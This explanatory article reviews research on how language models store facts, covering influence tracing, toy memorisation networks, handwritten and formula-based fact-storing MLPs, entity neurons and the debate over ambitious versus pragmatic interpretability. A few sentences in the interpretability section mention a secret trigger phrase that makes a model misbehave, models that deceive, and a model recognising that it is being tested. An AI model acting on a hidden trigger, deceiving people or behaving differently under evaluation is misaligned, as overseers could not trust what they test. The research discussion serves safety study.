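The documents that most influence a model's answer often don't state the fact. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched the entire training corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, about 365 million passages. An ordinary keyword search was better than their influence method at finding passages that stated a given fact. But training the model for one more step on the influence method's passages raised the probability of the right answer more than training it on the keyword search's passages. Many of the influence method's passages only reinforced general expectations about a name, a common entity or a type of relation. As models grew and trained on more text, the most influential passages more often stated the fact.

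The method is easier to check with false or invented facts, because researchers know where the model learned them. In *DATE-LM* (2025), researchers trained a model on false facts, such as that an Italian cheese comes from Canada. They then removed the ten highest-ranked examples for each entity and retrained the model. It gave fewer false answers when attribution methods had ranked the examples than when simpler baselines had.

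Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that standard methods fail when many documents teach the same fact. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. With one document per fact, a method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. Part of the problem is the usual training loss, which makes a token's gradient proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. The gradient therefore almost disappears once the model has learned the fact well. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, the share of correct documents found rose by 35 to 72 percentage points.

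Sindlinger and colleagues had less success with real facts. Among the ten sentences with the highest influence on each answer, only 19% named both entities in the fact, while 66% named just one. The methods may be inaccurate, or the model may have learned from indirect evidence, as the retraining results suggest. As of late 2026, influence functions can partly explain why a model recalls a fact, but they don't show how its layers carry out the lookup.

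### What researchers concluded about interpretability

In his comment on the opening post by Nanda and colleagues, Chan agreed that memorisation is a major reason for pessimism about fully reverse-engineering large networks. He hoped that no "interesting" cognition depends much on unreadable lookup. Researchers might never know how a model stores its facts, or even have a complete list of them, but they could still recognise the circuits that use those facts for something dangerous. He compared this to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program. You can explain much of its performance by its search procedure without understanding the networks inside it. A secret trigger phrase that makes a model misbehave would be a difficult case. Researchers might find the circuit for the bad behaviour, but the phrase itself could be an arbitrary memory, with no rule for working it out.

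Nanda reviewed the project about a year after publication, for LessWrong's annual review of older posts. He still thought the idea had been worth trying, but he had mostly concluded that reverse-engineering facts in superposition is "cursed" and that researchers should try other approaches, such as transcoders, which replace an MLP layer with a wider, more readable approximation. He said the project, along with other evidence, had helped move him away from ambitious interpretability. He also said it had taken much longer than it should have, and that he had seen little work that built on it.

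By 2025 he was saying this about the field as a whole. In an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said that the ambitious vision "just hasn't worked out very well". He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive, but he thought it had a high chance of being moderately important for safety.

At the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team would stop aiming for complete reverse-engineering. They would instead work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure their progress on concrete tasks. They were disappointed with what ambitious work had achieved, including their own, and said that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviour of current models. Nanda (2025) gave two main examples in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Anthropic had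 used a very simple technique to stop a model from recognising that it was being tested, and his own team had spent the first half of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders and learned little from it.

Neither the announcement nor the talk gives the work on athletes as a reason for the change of strategy. Nanda links the two only in his review, where he says the project influenced his own views. A footnote to the announcement does resemble the earlier advice to treat fact lookup as a black box. The team think networks have some readable structure that drives most of their important behaviour, along with a long tail of messy heuristics that also affect performance. They are willing to ignore the messy part or limit its effects, though they say the change of strategy doesn't depend on this view.

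*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a reply published days later, disagrees with the change and defends the goal of fully understanding networks. It cites progress in finding simpler circuits that match what networks compute, including recent work on networks with sparse circuits.

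## What later work found in toy networks and real models

Unlike with Pythia, Nanda and colleagues knew every fact that Google DeepMind's unpublished toy networks had learned, and they could generate as many more as they liked. The toy networks were still no easier to interpret. The best public evidence about such networks comes from people who later built their own.

### Adding up simple tables

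In 2025, the blogger Boris the Brave trained a network to memorise a table of random bits and described the results in *Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization*. The network adds a vector for the row to a vector for the column, passes the sum through one layer of ReLU neurons, and predicts whether the entry is 0 or 1. The rows could stand for first names and the columns for surnames.

The network learned the table perfectly once it had about half as many parameters as the table had entries. A 100-by-100 table contains 10,000 random bits, so about 5,000 parameters are enough, which is 2 bits per parameter. A 3-by-3 table shows how neurons can share this work:

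| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two neurons can store it. Each computes max(0, r + c − 1), where r is its weight for the row and c is its weight for the column.

| | Weights for rows 1, 2, 3 | Weights for columns 1, 2, 3 | Entries where it outputs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | The four corners |
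| Neuron B | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | The top two entries of the middle column |

Adding the two outputs gives the whole table. This supports the premise that every neuron is a lookup table, but it also shows that a neuron can't produce every possible table. In the 100-by-100 case, a neuron's 10,000 outputs follow from 201 numbers: one weight for each row, one for each column and a threshold. That description is much shorter than the full table, but it doesn't mean anything to people, because the labels are random and rows 1 and 3 have nothing in common that would explain why neuron A groups them.

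Unlike this example, the trained networks had arbitrary decimal weights, neurons that could subtract as well as add, and a solution that involved nearly all of the neurons. The blogger's best handmade design stored only 1.58 bits per parameter, so he couldn't fully explain what training had found. In Pythia, the layers used for recall depended on one another's outputs, whereas he had assumed that a language model uses several layers only because it needs more neurons.

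### Writing the weights by hand

In 2026, two interpretability researchers issued a public challenge to close this kind of gap. Participants get a list of random facts, each mapping a pair of tokens to a label, and have to write the weights of a small network that stores them. They can use formulas or step-by-step procedures, but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. The reasoning is that if you understand how a network stores facts, you should be able to build one that stores them without training it. You can then measure your understanding by comparing how many facts your network and a trained one can hold.

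To choose the network for the challenge, the pair trained small transformers with different parts removed. An MLP layer let the transformers learn 60% to 373% more facts, a larger effect than any other change. Replacing attention with a sum of two token vectors worked at least as well as keeping it. This makes the toy network a reasonable stand-in for Pythia's lookup, which also starts from a sum of name vectors.

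Their own solution assigns each label its own set of neurons, and the sets overlap. For each neuron, the procedure chooses token weights of −1, 0 or 1 so that the neuron outputs exactly zero for every fact whose label it is assigned to, and is active for as many other facts as possible. An active neuron lowers the score of every label it is assigned to. The right label therefore always scores zero, and a wrong label scores below zero if at least one of its neurons is active.

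Suppose basketball is assigned neurons 1 and 2, baseball 2 and 3, and American football 1 and 3. For Michael Jordan, neurons 1 and 2 must output zero. If neuron 3 outputs 2, basketball scores 0 and the other two sports score −2. If neuron 3 also outputs zero, all three sports tie and the lookup fails. The construction uses zeros as the signal because a ReLU turns every negative input into exactly zero. Active neurons vary in strength, so if they were the signal, a few strong ones could give the wrong label the highest score.

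When 90% accuracy was enough, the capacity of the handwritten networks grew with size almost as fast as that of trained networks, but the trained networks held about 9.7 times as many facts. Training only the output weights of the handwritten networks reduced this ratio to about 3.5. When the networks had to be perfectly accurate, the fully handwritten ones fell further behind as they grew, and the ratio reached about 27.

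This method shows that a network can store random facts in a readable way, but trained networks seem to work differently. They appear to mark labels with active neurons, and their weights vary more smoothly. A trained network somewhat resembled a handwritten one when it had to learn only as many facts as the handwritten one could hold. Its input weights then formed three clusters, one negative, one near zero and one positive. In networks trained to their full capacity, the weights were much more spread out. Networks with spare capacity may therefore be easier to read, although the evidence is limited to plots of a few networks.

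One of the two researchers later commented that AI agents had found handwritten solutions that performed about as well as trained networks, and sometimes slightly better. The researcher was still checking the solutions before publication, and had asked the agents to look for ones whose weights also resembled those of trained networks. This resemblance matters because, as the pair acknowledge, two networks can store the same number of facts in different ways.

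### A readable network for any table

The pair also found a much simpler method for networks with one more neuron than there are tokens in the vocabulary. Suppose the first token is a first name, the second is a surname, and the sports are numbered: 1 for baseball, 2 for basketball and 3 for American football. The network has one neuron for each first name, and "Michael" switches off all of these except its own. The weight from each surname to each first-name neuron is the number of the sport for that full name. "Jordan" therefore sends a 2 to the Michael neuron, which outputs 2 while the other first-name neurons output 0.

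The extra neuron always outputs 1, which lets the network turn this number into a choice of sport. If the active first-name neuron outputs h, the score for sport number c can be

score = 2ch − c²

For h = 2, the three scores are 3, 4 and 3, so basketball has the highest score. The method works without errors for any table, and you can read each fact directly from a single weight.

This is a counterexample to the strongest version of Google DeepMind's argument. The weights contain the full table, but we can also explain how the network finds an entry. It selects the row for the first name and reads the column for the surname. A defender of the argument could reply that the Michael neuron's output is already the answer, so there is no meaningful step before it.

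The pair doubt that training would find this solution, because only two neurons are active for each fact. Pythia's vocabulary also has about five times as many tokens as a layer has neurons, so it couldn't use the method for every possible first token. But a network may be able to use a solution that training doesn't find. One of the pair's architectures learned surprisingly few facts, at most 504 in a reader's replication. When the reader copied in the weights of a similar network, that architecture stored 672 facts perfectly.

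### Storing facts with a formula

*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), by researchers mostly at Stanford University, gives formulas for the weights of gated MLPs that store facts. In a gated MLP, a common type in recent language models, each neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input, usually after applying a non-linear function to one of them. The researchers assign each possible answer a short numerical code. They choose one set of input weights at random and solve a system of linear equations for the other, so that each input produces exactly the code for its answer. A final linear step expands the code into an output that the rest of the model can use.

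If the answers' vectors are well spread out, this method's parameter count grows in proportion to F log V, where F is the number of facts and V is the number of possible answers. No method can improve on this growth rate, because storing an answer chosen at random from V possibilities takes log₂V bits. Trained MLPs follow the same rate but need about one-twentieth as many parameters. When Dugan and colleagues kept their two-part design but trained both parts with gradient descent, the gap shrank to a factor of about four.

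Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler formula:

MLP(x) = B(Ax ⊙ Gx)

Here A and G are random matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. To get B, you multiply each fact's answer vector by the neuron activations for its input and add up the results across all facts. Given a new input, the network in effect compares it with every stored input and adds up the stored answers, each weighted by the square of the similarity.

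The square matters for names. Suppose all the name vectors are at right angles and have equal length, and we scale each full name to length 1. "Michael Jordan" then has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with "Michael Duncan" and 0 with "Tim Duncan". If the network has stored that Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan play basketball, the evidence for basketball is:

| Input | Without squaring | With squaring |
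|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| Michael Duncan (invented) | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |

Without the square, the network can't distinguish the real player from the invented one. The random matrices only approximate the squared similarity, and other facts add noise, but both problems shrink as the layer gets wider. The number of parameters again grows at the best possible rate. An improved version that fits the weights by least squares needs 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a trained MLP, but at most three times as many when both are inside a one-layer transformer.

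The neurons in this network have no individual meanings because their input weights are random, but we can still explain in a sentence how the layer works. This weakens the premise that an explanation needs intermediate states we can describe one by one. Google DeepMind's team suspected that this sort of explanation would be of little use, but Garcia and colleagues found one use for it. They trained a one-layer transformer to rely on a separate MLP for its facts, then replaced that MLP with one whose weights they had calculated for a revised list of facts. On a combined measure of successful edits and side effects, this scored above 0.98 with up to 10% of the facts changed, compared with 0.847 for the best existing editing method.

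Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP can be rewritten exactly as a similarity-weighted sum over a set of examples, if you choose the right measure of similarity. But as with the neuron tables, this applies equally to networks that generalise, so it doesn't show that a trained network stores facts this way. The rewriting also requires at least as many examples as neurons, so 1,500 athletes are too few for a Pythia layer with about 10,000 neurons. *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, a shorter account of the work, still lists how pretrained language models store facts as an open question.

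### Facts in the embeddings

The handmade networks show what is possible, but not what training produces. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more complete account of a network trained by gradient descent on random facts. The network, a one-layer transformer, learned up to 16 facts about each of 4,096 subjects. Each input was a subject and a relation, such as a person and "birthplace", and the correct answer was random.

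The network stored the facts in its embeddings, the vectors it learned for the subjects. Each subject's vector was roughly a sum of 16 parts, one for each answer, and the MLP picked out the part for the relation being asked about. With 128 numbers per vector, the network learned all 65,536 facts. When the researchers fixed the vectors at random values, so that the other weights had to store the facts, the network needed 512 numbers per vector.

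Several experiments support this account. Using a linear map for each relation, the researchers could read the right answer from a subject's vector, even for subjects they hadn't used to fit the map. When they changed one answer inside a vector, the network gave the new answer for that relation and mostly kept the others. They then invented a new set of facts and calculated subject vectors to encode it. Without retraining, the MLP answered many of the new questions correctly, so it can't simply have memorised the original facts.

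The account also predicts which errors the network makes when its vectors are too short. The parts then overlap, so the MLP should sometimes select the wrong one and give, for example, a person's occupation instead of their birthplace. Such mix-ups made up 78% to 84% of the errors, compared with the 0.37% expected by chance.

In this case, training on a pure memorisation task produced meaningful internal structure. This counts against the idea that such tasks lead only to unreadable networks, but much of Google DeepMind's argument still holds. The embeddings are a lookup table with one row per subject, and the readable part of the network works on the embeddings retrieved from it. Each subject was also a single token, so the network never had to combine a first name with a surname, the step that nobody could explain in Pythia. The result fits the advice to treat early layers as a source of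 embeddings and study how later layers use them.

The evidence from real language models is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models and could often read facts about people, companies, films and other entities from the vector at the last token of the name. The probes worked best about 50% to 80% of the way through the models, and noticeably worse on the input embeddings. This suggests that real models build such vectors over many layers, but the researchers didn't intervene on the vectors to check whether the models use the facts the way the toy network does.

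### Neurons for famous names

Yona and colleagues did intervene on real models, to test whether single neurons give access to what a model knows about an entity. They chose 200 well-known people, places, films and other entities, and put each name into prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name and measured how far its activation was from its usual level on 399 general prompts. For each entity, they picked the neuron with the highest score:

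score = (average activation)² / (standard deviation across the prompts)

The method favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the neurons it chose were in the first six of the model's 28 layers. It usually chose the same neuron for Barack Obama when his name was misspelled, and the same neuron for Paris when the word was written in other scripts.

The researchers first tested the neurons by multiplying their activations by factors down to −3. On a scale where 1 is normal recall, the model's recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test. But multiplying by a negative number removes a neuron's contribution and also pushes the model in the opposite direction, so the test doesn't show that simply removing the neuron would stop the model recalling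 facts about Obama.

In the second test, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the internal values of an average entity, and activated a single neuron associated with the original entity. For questions the model could answer when it saw the name, a correct answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the best activation strength for each entity separately, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than a fixed strength would.

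Results in other model families were much weaker. The last column counts entities for which activating the neurons restored enough of the right answer's probability and clearly beat the controls. The researchers could activate up to five neurons per entity in this comparison, though one was nearly always enough in Qwen2.5.

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test, out of 200 | Entities that also passed the activation test |
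|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

Qwen2.5 is thus the only one of these models with good evidence that single neurons work this way for many entities. Even there, some entities share a neuron, such as Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, or Japan and the Empire of Japan. Many of the other entities have one-word names, such as Paris or the film *Up*, so the model may not need to combine several tokens to recognise them. The people are the closest comparison to Pythia's athletes, and 26 of their 48 neurons passed the suppression test.

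These neurons are evidence against the assumption that training always favours unreadable solutions. "Is Barack Obama" is a meaningful intermediate state, and in Qwen2.5 it seems to help the model reach several facts about him. But finding the neuron explains only how the model recognises the name, not how the neuron's output leads to the name of Obama's wife, and that step could still be an unreadable lookup. The first six layers have only about 114,000 neurons, so the model can't have a separate one for every entity it has read about.

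The findings in Qwen2.5 don't contradict Google DeepMind's seemingly opposite results on Michael Jordan's nine facts, because models clearly differ and Yona and colleagues didn't test Pythia. Yona and colleagues also chose famous entities, whereas most of the 1,500 athletes are much less well known. A model might use dedicated neurons for a few very common names and spread the rest across many neurons, but that alone wouldn't explain why Pythia seems to have no dedicated neuron for Jordan, since he is famous too.
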